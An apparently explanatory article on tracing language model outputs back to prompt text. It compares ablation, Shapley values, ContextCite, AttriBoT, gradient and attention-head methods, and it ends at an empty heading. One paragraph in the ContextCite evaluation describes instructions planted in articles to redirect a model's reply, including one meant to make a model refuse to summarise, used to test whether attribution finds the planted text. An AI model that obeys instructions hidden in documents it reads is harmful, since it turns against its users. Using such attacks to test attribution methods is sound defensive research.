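# Causal attribution of language model outputs to source tokens, compared with attribution by attention heads

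## What does it mean to attribute an output to an earlier token?

Attribution means tracing a piece of generated text back to what produced it, or to what supports it. A language model writes by continuing earlier text, which may include instructions, a question, documents fetched by a search system, and the words it has generated so far. One can therefore ask which parts of that text were responsible for a given stretch of output. To answer this, researchers commonly either remove some of the earlier text and measure how much less likely the output becomes, or look at the model's attention weights, which are numbers that describe how heavily each step of generation draws on each earlier position. Looking at the weights takes far less computation, because the model already calculates them while generating. Whether the two methods give the same answer depends a good deal on what "responsible"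 means.

### Tokens, probabilities and spans

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, in which "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it but splits into "R" and "alph" when none does. An "earlier token" can therefore be only part of a word, which is why a heat map may highlight half a name.

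Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Generation picks one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a longer stretch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} \log p(y_i \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

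Here $Y$ is the stretch of text being scored, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token, and $X$ is all the text before $Y$. If $Y$ has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30 (in natural logarithms). Halving the probability lowers the log-probability by 0.69 whatever the starting level, so drops are comparable between likely and unlikely sentences. Since $Y$ already exists, scoring it doesn't require generating new text. The model runs over $X$ and $Y$ together and gives the probability of each token in $Y$, a procedure called teacher forcing.

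A limitation of this quantity is that it applies only to an exact string of words. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) discusses a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a document from the training data led the model to answer "3,475,000 meters" instead, the original wording would have become less probable even though the content stayed the same. The same limitation applies to text in a prompt.

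The stretch $Y$ is the target, the text whose origin someone wants explained. A source is a unit of earlier text that can receive credit for it. Both have to be chosen, and the choices affect the explanation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, is shown a report of an American football match and asked how many yards Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. The model answers 21 yards and adds that he made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The explanation has to cover all three distances if the target is the whole reply, but only one number if the target is the first "21". In the second case, the words of the reply before that number become part of $X$.

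The size of the source unit is also a choice. The relevant sentence in the match report also mentions a two-yard touchdown run by another player, Arian Foster, so a score for the whole sentence doesn't show which half influenced the output. Scoring each token would separate the halves, but it would produce many more scores, each for a unit too small to mean much alone. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on attributing answers to the documents in a prompt, mostly uses sentences, though its definition allows anything from a word to a document. The 2025 paper extends the idea to any earlier text, including the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

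### Causing a claim and supporting it

Worledge and colleagues objected that "attribution" was being used for two unrelated things. In work on citations, it meant finding a source that backs up the output, which they proposed calling corroborative attribution. In work on training data, it meant finding the training example that influenced the output, which they proposed calling contributive attribution. They defined contribution by comparing the model with one trained without the source. *ContextCite* applied contributive attribution to the prompt instead of the training data, to identify the sources that cause the model to generate a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support or imply the statement, whether or not the model used them.

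Contributive and corroborative attribution give different results when the model misreads a source. Suppose the model had answered that Rackers' shortest field goal was 2 yards, having mistaken Foster's two-yard touchdown run for a kick. The sentence about the run caused that answer, and deleting it would very likely change the answer. But the sentence doesn't support the answer, because it also lists Rackers' kicks as 21 and 25 yards. A corroborative method that works properly would therefore return no source, while a contributive method would return the misread sentence, which a person checking the answer would most want to see. Cohen-Wang and colleagues base part of their case for contributive attribution on such misreadings.

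A passage can also support a claim that it had no part in producing. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) calls a citation correct if the cited passage entails the claim, and faithful only if the passage also causally influenced the claim. If a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

Corroboration and contribution also require different kinds of evidence. Corroboration is a relation between two pieces of text. Worledge and colleagues list three tests for it, none of which requires running the model: the output appears word for word in the source, paraphrases it, or follows logically from it. They point out that a different model that produced the same output would have the same supporting sources. Contribution is a fact about one model on one input, so comparing texts cannot establish it.

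Provenance, a third notion, is close to contribution but distinct from it. It concerns whether the content of the target came from a particular source or from knowledge stored in the model's weights. Abbas and colleagues label a claim "contextual" if it came from the retrieved passages and "parametric" if it came from the weights. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) illustrates why this matters with an example based on a real case that went against Air Canada. An airline's chatbot tells a customer that he has 90 days to claim a bereavement fare, but no such rule exists and he never gets the refund. If the airline had known where the chatbot's answer came from, it could have checked the answer against its official policy. Confusingly, the paper uses "contributive attribution" for this choice between context and weights.

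Provenance and contribution differ because text can change an answer without supplying its content. Without the word "shortest" in the question about Rackers, the model may well open with a different number. The word therefore contributes to the answer, even though the 21 came from the match report.

### Inside one attention head

We can measure the effect of removing a token without access to the model's internals, but we need that access to use attention weights. What a head computes determines fairly directly what we can and cannot learn from its attention weights.

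In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token begins as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. The result is the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the current position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

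Attention heads are the parts of the model that move information between positions. At step $t$, a head multiplies the residual vector at position $t$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_t$. It uses a second learned matrix to compute a key, $k_j$, for every position $j$ up to and including $t$. The dot product of the query and each key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for how well the two match. Softmax then converts the scores into attention weights, $\alpha_{t,j}$, which are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

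So far the head has only settled where to read. A third matrix gives each position a value vector, $v_j$, which holds what the head takes from that position if it reads there. In the notation of Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, lightly simplified, the contribution of position $j$ at step $t$ is

$$o_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O\, v_j$$

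where $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight, a single number between 0 and 1, and $v_j$ is the value vector, often only 64 or 128 numbers long. $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, which training has fixed and which maps the short value vector back to the full width of the residual stream. The result, $o_{t,j}$, is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$ on account of position $j$. Summing over all $j$ gives the head's whole output.

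The attention weight scales the vector $W_O v_j$ but does not change its direction, which determines which tokens become more likely. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separable from what it moves, and they call the two parts the QK circuit (query and key) and the OV circuit (output and value). Gema and colleagues give an example of a question whose answer is the name "Yuki". A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" in the context and write a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki".

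To see what a contribution does for a particular token $y$, one takes its dot product with $u_y$, the row of the final matrix that belongs to $y$. The number $u_y^\top o_{t,j}$ is the direct push that position $j$, through this head, gives to the logit of $y$. It can be negative, when the head makes the token less likely. An attention weight cannot be, so a table of weights has no way to mark a source that counted against the output. (How often heads attend strongly to text that they make little use of is an empirical matter, and a later one.)

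All of this describes one head. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, or 9,216 heads, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. Each head has its own attention weights at every step, and the weights differ from head to head, so there is no single answer to what the model attended to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plot three heads of Phi-3.5-mini on the football question. Head 4 in layer 19 gives high weight to "27", "21" and "25". The other two, in layers 6 and 25, give high weight to parts of the match report with no obvious connection to the reply.

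MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers. They multiply the vector at each position by one matrix, apply a nonlinear function, multiply by another matrix, and add the result back to the vector. They don't move information between positions, but they change the vectors that later heads read. They also contribute to the output directly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the logits as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original token vector. Only the head terms have attention weights, so even a perfect interpretation of every attention weight would leave part of the sum unexplained.

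### Four questions under one word

Four questions are now on the table, and the literature does not always keep them apart. For the football example, with the answer "21 yards" as target, they come out like this:

| Question | What gets a score | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does a head look? | Earlier positions, for one head | The head's attention weights: high on "27", "21" and "25" for head 4 in layer 19 |
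| Which heads matter to the output? | Attention heads | Each head's push on the logit of "21", or the effect of disabling the head |
| Which sources matter to the output? | Units of earlier text | The fall in the answer's log-probability when a sentence goes missing |
| Which sources support the output? | Units of earlier text | A reading of the match report: the sentence with the 21- and 25-yard kicks, plus the one with the 27-yard kick, since "shortest" needs all three |

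"Attention-head attribution" can name either of the top two rows, since some writers use it for crediting tokens according to a head's attention weights and others for crediting the heads themselves. Gema and colleagues' score ranks heads by what their outputs contribute towards the answer. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) also ranks heads, combining a head's share of its layer's attention output with the projection of its activation onto the logit direction. Both are head attribution, and identifying the sources would take a further step. A score for a source computed from the attention weights it receives is better called an attention-based source score. Ferrando and colleagues make much the same distinction between input attribution and model component attribution.

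"Which heads matter" can mean which heads contribute most to the output, or which contribute specifically to the task. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) trace credit backwards from the output through the heads and MLP layers on a single run, without removing any components. One of their tests uses prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should supply "Alice". Components in the lowest layer received high credit both on these prompts and on matched prompts without the task. Components that earlier intervention experiments had tied to the task received far less credit when the task was absent. A component can therefore contribute heavily whether or not the prompt contains the task, and Chen and colleagues needed the comparison prompts to detect this.

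Inferring an output's source from a head's attention requires even more assumptions. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention weight on one sentence while the model writes an answer. This shows that the sentence produced the answer only if the vectors at those positions still carry the sentence's content, the head's output favours the answer, and later layers don't cancel that contribution. There must also be no other head that would supply the same information from elsewhere, because then removing the sentence wouldn't change the answer.

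## How is a source's effect measured by removing it?

In the football example, measuring a source's effect by removal means deleting the sentence with Rackers' 21- and 25-yard kicks, leaving the rest of the match report and the question in place, and scoring "21 yards" again. The result depends on how the sentence is removed and on what else the prompt contains, and the procedure takes a lot of computation when the prompt is long.

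### Leave-one-out

Start with a target $Y$ that the model has already written, and split the earlier text $X$, or the part of it that could deserve credit, into $d$ sources $s_1, \dots, s_d$. Run the model once over everything and record $\log p(Y \mid X)$. Then delete $s_1$, run the model over the remaining text with the same $Y$, and record the new log-probability. Put $s_1$ back, delete $s_2$, and carry on to the end. The leave-one-out score of source $i$ is

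$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \setminus s_i)$$

A negative score means that the target is more likely without the source, so the source counted against the output.

The procedure takes one forward pass per source plus one for the full text (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*), and the full-text pass needs no extra computation if one keeps the probabilities from generation. The number of sources can be large. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on datasets including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and TyDi QA, which supplies a whole Wikipedia article. HotpotQA prompts average 42 sentences, while TyDi QA prompts average 166 and reach 872. A longer prompt needs more passes, and each pass processes more text, so doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the computation. However, the passes can run in parallel, and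 one set serves every statement in the reply, since each pass gives the probability of every token in the reply.

### What removal changes besides the content

Deleting a sentence moves all later text to an earlier position and puts two previously separated sentences next to each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. A target statement about Charlie's travels then becomes less likely, partly because the last sentence has changed meaning, but leave-one-out attributes the whole drop to the deleted sentence. Document titles cause a similar problem. In HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep each title in the prompt as long as any sentence of the document remains, so deleting the last remaining sentence also deletes the title. When the sources are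 single words, many deletions leave ungrammatical text.

Masking, an alternative, leaves the source tokens in place but prevents later positions from attending to them. It sets the match scores between later queries and the source's keys to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first position changes the other two to 0.73 and 0.27. The mask has to cover every later position in every layer. If it covered only the positions where the model writes its answer, positions between the source and the answer could still attend to the source and pass its content on.

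A mask that covers everything has the same effect as deleting the source and leaving a gap in the position numbers. It therefore preserves distances but doesn't solve the pronoun problem, because "He" still has only John to refer to. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, use a graded mask, in which a number between 0 and 1 controls how strongly to suppress each token. They note that there is no consensus on how to implement partial removal.

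A placeholder of the same length also preserves positions, and it keeps the neighbouring sentences apart. But a placeholder is text too. A row of identical filler tokens in the middle of an article is unlike most of what a model meets in training, and it may lower the probability of a fluent answer for that reason alone. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a filler by averaging over every token that could have stood in the same place:

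$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(Y \mid X)}{\sum_{x'} B(x')\, p(Y \mid X_{\mu \to x'})}$$

Here $X_{\mu \to x'}$ is the prompt with token $x'$ at position $\mu$, and $B(x')$ is the probability of finding $x'$ there given the words on both sides. A language model predicts each token only from those before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to obtain $B$ from the model's next-token probabilities. The average gives most weight to replacements that fit the sentence.

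It also measures something slightly different from deletion. If the surrounding words already determine a token, nearly all the weight in the average goes to that same token, and the score is close to zero even if deleting it would do damage. In their experiments, tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones with few plausible alternatives. The method is expensive, since an exact sum requires a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven prompts, with models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters. (Replacing a fact with one particular different fact, such as 31 yards for 21, serves another purpose, which is to test where the content of the answer came from.)

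Each of these operations changes something besides the content it removes. Cohen-Wang et al. and Liu et al. both use deletion, so their results include the effects of any resulting shifts in position and meaning.

### When two sources contain the same fact

Redundancy is a more serious problem for leave-one-out, and a cleaner way of removing sources would not fix it. In an example with invented numbers, sources A and B state the same fact, which the target depends on, and source C matters a little.

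| Sources in the prompt | Log-probability of the target | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −0.1 | 90% |
| A and C, or B and C | −0.2 | 82% |
| A and B | −0.6 | 55% |
| A alone, or B alone | −0.7 | 50% |
| C alone | −4.1 | 1.7% |
| None | −4.6 | 1.0% |

Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.1, B a score of 0.1 and C a score of 0.5, so C ranks first. But removing C still leaves the target with a probability of 55%, while removing both A and B leaves it with less than 2%. A and B both supply the fact, so it stays in the prompt when only one of them is removed, and leave-one-out never removes both. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the model didn't use the source or that it did but had a backup.

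Real prompts often contain the same information in more than one place. In a news article that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, two sentences state in nearly the same words that a director of an online gambling firm was arrested over a £21m fraud. Search systems can also retrieve the same passage more than once, and Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before running leave-one-out.

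A more thorough remedy is to measure what a source adds to every possible combination of the others and take an average. Shapley values do this. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of the target when the prompt contains only the sources in $S$, and let $N$ be the set of all $d$ sources. The Shapley value of source $i$ is

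$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average amount by which source $i$ raises the log-probability when the sources are added one at a time to an empty prompt, taken over all orderings. A raises the log-probability by 3.9 in the half of the orderings where it comes before B, and by only 0.1 in the other half. The average is 2.0 for A and, by symmetry, for B, while C always adds 0.5. These values sum to 4.5, the whole difference between the full prompt and the empty one, whereas the leave-one-out scores sum to 0.7.

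Shapley values identify the right sources here, but A's value of 2.0 is the midpoint between a case where removing A has a large effect and one where it has almost none, and no single deletion has that effect. The leave-one-out score of 0.1 is the right measure of whether the model would still give the answer without document A, while the Shapley value is better for finding which text the answer is based on.

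The exact calculation needs $2^d$ runs, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98 sentences, so in practice researchers sample random orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 orders for prompts of around ten sentences. At 95% confidence, its error bound for that setting guarantees only that the sampling error is within about half of the full range of $v$. The paper also replaces the language model with a network of 3 million parameters, trained to rank sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting evidence above the rest. Its scores therefore reflect what annotators considered relevant, not what caused a particular language model's output. The paper reports that leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences scores near zero while Shapley values resist this, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

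### ContextCite's linear surrogate

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also vary many sources at once, but they fit a simple model to the results instead of averaging over all subsets. ContextCite works as follows:

1. For each of the $d$ sources, toss a fair coin to decide whether it stays. Record the outcome as a vector $v$ of ones (kept) and zeros (deleted).
2. Run the language model on the remaining text and record the probability of the target, $f(v) = p(Y \mid X_v)$.
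3. Convert the probability to the logit scale, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$.
4. Repeat until there are $n$ such pairs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use between 32 and 256.
5. Fit a linear model to the pairs with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

6. Take the fitted weight $w_j$ as the score of source $j$.

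Step 3 applies the logit function because a linear model can predict any number, while probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The function maps probabilities onto the whole number line. (A transformer's raw vocabulary scores are also called logits, but here the function applies to the probability of the whole target.) Because the fitted model is linear, each weight estimates how much the presence of a source adds to the logit, whatever else is in the prompt, so the weights can serve directly as scores.

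With the invented numbers, a linear fit to all eight subsets without the LASSO penalty gives weights of 2.8 for A, 2.8 for B and 1.4 for C. The order is now correct because random ablation removes A and B together a quarter of the time.

The LASSO penalty reduces the number of runs the method needs. Ordinary regression with 98 sentences has to determine 98 weights and an intercept, so it needs at least 99 runs. The penalty sets weights to exactly zero unless the data strongly support another value, so it works well when few sources matter. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article, and two of the sentences are mainly responsible for the answer. The logit-scaled probabilities fall into four clusters, one for each combination of those two sentences being included or removed. Since each sentence is included or removed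 at random, independently of the others, an irrelevant sentence is unlikely to match the pattern of the clusters over 32 runs. Known results for this kind of regression show that the number of runs needed is on the order of $k \log d$, where $k$ is the number of sources that matter and $d$ is the total number of sources. Doubling the article to 196 sentences would raise $\log d$ by only 15%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether only a few sources matter by counting a source as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the statement by at least a factor of two. The count was usually small, even for long contexts, on both CNN DailyMail, a collection of news articles to summarise, and Natural Questions, which pairs search queries with Wikipedia articles. But this test deletes one source at a time, so it misses redundant sources. In the invented example it would count no source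 as relevant, since deleting A changes the probability by a factor of 1.1 and deleting C by a factor of 1.65, both below two. Their other evidence doesn't have this weakness. With few ablations, LASSO predicted the results of new random ablations more accurately than ordinary regression did, and one would expect this only if most weights are close to zero.

### Where linearity fails

A linear model assumes that each source adds the same amount whatever else is present, which is false for redundant sources. For A, B and C, the surrogate fitted above predicts that deleting A alone would lower the target's probability from 96% to 57%, but the probability actually falls from 90% to 82%. The surrogate identifies A as important but greatly overstates the effect of deleting it.

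More copies make the problem worse. Suppose five sentences state the same fact, and the target loses 4.0 in log-probability only when all five are missing. Leave-one-out gives each of them zero. If random ablation deletes each sentence with probability one half, all five are missing in one of every 32 ablations on average, so a run of 32 may never include that case. Even with unlimited ablations, a sentence matters only when the other four are absent, which happens one time in 16, so a linear fit to the log-probability would give it a weight of 0.25. Its Shapley value would be 0.8, because the first sentence added gets credit for the full 4.0, and each sentence is first in a fifth of the orders. With enough repetition, random ablation also fails to detect the cause, though it works with more copies than leave-one-out does.

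Kernel SHAP instead fits the surrogate so that its weights estimate Shapley values, which handle redundant sources better. It does this by weighting the ablations according to how many sources they keep. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's uniform sampling picked out more influential sources than Kernel SHAP, especially with few ablations. On their datasets, the better handling of redundancy evidently didn't make up for the noisier estimates.

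Linearity also fails in the opposite case, when an answer needs two facts from separate sentences. Deleting either sentence ruins the answer, so leave-one-out gives each the full effect, and the scores add up to twice the loss from deleting both. A linear surrogate gives each sentence about half of the effect.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether a linear fit is good enough on a given prompt by keeping a few ablations out of the fit and testing whether the surrogate predicts their results.

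### How ContextCite compares with other methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples per dataset, using two metrics. The top-k drop is how far the target's log-probability falls when a method's k highest-scoring sources are removed together. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. The baselines were leave-one-out, the average attention weight over all heads and layers, the size of the gradient with respect to each source's token vectors, and the similarity in meaning between source and target.

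| Model | Datasets | ContextCite compared with the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, TyDi QA | Ahead with 32 ablations; average attention comes close |
| Phi-3-mini | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, TyDi QA | Ahead with 32 ablations; average attention does poorly |
| Mistral-7B | TyDi QA, MS MARCO | Ahead with 32 ablations |
| Llama-3-70B | CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA | Ahead with 32 ablations, against fewer baselines |
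| Llama-3-8B, with words as sources | DROP | Level or ahead, but with a lower LDS than for sentences |

No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k drop when k is 1, because leave-one-out picks the source whose removal alone causes the largest drop. ContextCite can do better only when three or five sources are removed together, because interactions between sources then begin to matter. The gradient baseline and two variants of it trailed on every model and dataset.

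The method's weaker result for words on a reading-comprehension benchmark is consistent with the explanation for its success with sentences. A statement may depend on many words at once, so the method has less sparsity to exploit, and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

These measures also favour methods built on ablation. *TokenShapley* (2025) objects that ContextCite directly optimises the log-probability drop. TokenShapley's own method compares stored vectors for the tokens in the context instead of rerunning the model on ablated prompts, and its drops on CNN DailyMail were comparable to ContextCite's. Plain similarity between text embeddings achieved a drop of only 0.46.

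Planted instructions are a less circular test because the experimenter knows the cause in advance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles and selected the cases where the instructions changed the model's reply. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. On Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of the handwritten attacks and 85% of the machine-optimised ones, with only about twenty examples of each kind. In one of the misses, the attack was supposed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York. The model did refuse, but ContextCite gave its highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini also refused when the planted text was absent, so ContextCite had probably found the true cause and the experimenters' label was wrong.

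ContextCite estimates that its method takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the reply. That is less than leave-one-out takes on most of the paper's datasets, but too much to run on every answer a busy system produces.

### AttriBoT's shortcuts

Liu and colleagues looked for ways to approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation. Their system, AttriBoT, combines several shortcuts, which they tested on leave-one-out scores from Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

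Of the ways to reduce computation, caching has the fewest drawbacks, because it leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding errors. In a model that reads from left to right, the keys and values at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones. When the tenth sentence is removed, the model can reuse the keys and values for the first nine and process only what follows. Averaged over all sources, this halves the work in theory, and Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times.

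Hierarchical attribution deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few whose removal has the largest effect (perhaps two out of ten), and runs leave-one-out on the sentences of this shortened text. This reduces computation by a factor that approaches the number of sentences per paragraph, about four on HotpotQA. The method assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores, and on HotpotQA the two had a correlation of 0.97. Redundancy also breaks this assumption. If A and B were in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph alone would have little effect, and the method might discard both before scoring their sentences. If it discarded only A's paragraph, A could no longer compensate for B's removal, and B would score 3.9 instead of 0.1.

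Replacing the large model with a small one from the same family reduces computation the most. The large model writes the answer, and the small proxy model scores it with each source removed. Computation falls in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 1-billion-parameter proxy needs one-seventieth as much as a 70-billion-parameter model. On HotpotQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama's scores correlated with the large model's at 0.94, and the 1-billion-parameter version's at 0.88. Another option is to use the proxy only to shortlist sources, which the large model then scores. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter proxy ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually high scores from the large model, so a shortlist of ten would miss the other 15%.

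### Does the 300-fold speed-up preserve the scores?

Liu and colleagues claim a speed-up of more than 300 times, with scores closer to the large model's leave-one-out scores than those of earlier methods. This is plausible because the speed-ups from the different shortcuts multiply. But by their formulas, caching and hierarchy combined with an 8-billion-parameter proxy give a speed-up of less than 100 times, and with a 3-billion-parameter proxy about 250 times at best. Speed-ups above 300 times presumably rely on the smallest proxies, whose scores agree least with the large model's.

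To measure fidelity, Liu and colleagues ran exact leave-one-out on the large model, used a statistical test to pick out the sources with unusually high scores, and checked how highly each faster method ranked them. Their summary measure, mean average precision, is 1 when a method always ranks those sources first. Their most specific figure for a 300-fold speed-up is a 10% drop in this measure on HotpotQA, but they got it by comparing the rankings with sentences that human annotators had marked as important. Agreement with annotators is evidence about which sentences support the answer, so it reflects corroboration more than contribution. They also report that their shortcuts stay closer to the human annotations than to the large model's own scores, so the drop in causal fidelity is probably larger than 10%.

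With Llama models, AttriBoT outperformed earlier methods on all three question-answering datasets at every level of compute. With Qwen, it did not offer a better trade-off between compute and fidelity than attention weights, which did unexpectedly well, with a mean average precision about ten points higher than on Llama. Using a proxy from a different model family, such as Mistral 7B in place of Llama 70B, lowered fidelity somewhat.

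AttriBoT outperformed other methods, including ContextCite, but they were scored on how closely they matched exact leave-one-out. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, a source's average effect across many prompts with about half the sources removed. In the invented example, it ranks A and B above C, which would count as a mistake under that scoring. The result therefore shows that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, but not which method better identifies the text that an answer depends on.

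AttriBoT doesn't guarantee the accuracy of its approximations for an individual prompt. Liaw and colleagues prove a conditional guarantee for a different method. They give each token a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked) and expand the target's log-probability as a Taylor series in these levels. A gradient gives the linear terms for all tokens at once, and derivatives in random directions provide estimates of the higher-order terms. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, then with 99% probability every estimated leave-one-out score is accurate to within an error proportional to a chosen $\varepsilon$. The number of model calls grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They found that the terms shrank in a way consistent with stability, and tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with a small retrieval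 task. Greater accuracy doesn't help with redundancy, because the method still estimates leave-one-out scores, and its estimates for A and B would be close to 0.1.

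## Can gradients or relevance propagation replace removal?

When the sources are tokens, leave-one-out on a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 runs of the model. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training neural networks, could avoid this. It starts from one number, such as the target's log-probability, and works backwards through the computation to find how fast that number would change with each input. One backward pass covers every token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example timed on one GPU, in which the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027.

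### The gradient as an estimate of a small change

A token can't change by a small amount, but its embedding can, which is the vector that represents it at the model's input. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $f(X)$ the log-probability of the target. For a small change $\delta$ to $x_i$ alone,

$$f(X + \delta) \approx f(X) + \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot \delta$$

The gradient norm, $\|\nabla_{x_i} f\|$, is the largest effect per unit of change that a tiny change to the embedding could have in any direction. It has no sign, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the target from one that counts against it. Replacing the embedding with zeros, so that $\delta = -x_i$, represents removing the token. The estimated fall in log-probability is then $x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$, a score known as input × gradient.

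Removal isn't a small change, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $x$ runs from 0 (source absent) to 1 (source present) and that the target has probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(8x - 4)}}$$

With the source, $p$ is 98.2%, and without it 1.8%, so removal lowers the log-probability by 4.0. But the gradient estimates a drop of only 0.14, which is the slope of the log-probability at $x = 1$, where the probability is already close to its ceiling. This underestimate gets worse as the model becomes more confident in its answer. Differentiating the logit, which here is $8x - 4$, would avoid this flattening, but the layers inside a network can saturate too.

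### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the slope over the whole way from "absent" to "present". It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for absence, and scores each coordinate by

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slopes at $x$ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 7.7, 6.7, 4.0, 1.3 and 0.3. Their average is 4.0, which is the true effect of removal. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, and Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues used 20 points in their comparison.

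When a prompt has more than one token, integrated gradients moves all the embeddings from the baseline together, and the scores add up to the difference in output between the full prompt and the baseline prompt. The method therefore divides up the effect of blanking every token, rather than measuring the effect of removing one. For example, suppose two redundant sources $a$ and $b$ contribute $a + b - ab$, so either alone gives the full value of 1. With both present, leave-one-out and the gradient give each source zero, while integrated gradients gives each 0.5, as Shapley values would.

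No baseline is obviously right for text. A vector of zeros isn't a word, and a padding token or an average embedding may be as unfamiliar to the model as the filler text discussed earlier. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$. At the input (0, 0) with baseline (−1, −1), the function is flat along the whole path and both scores are zero, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would change the output. The paper counts this as a failure of integrated gradients, but the scores are correct for that baseline. The function is zero at both ends of the path, so there is no difference in output to divide between $x_1$ and $x_2$. With (3, 0) as the baseline, $x_1$ would correctly score −1, and the method gives no rule for choosing between the two baselines.

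### Relevance propagation

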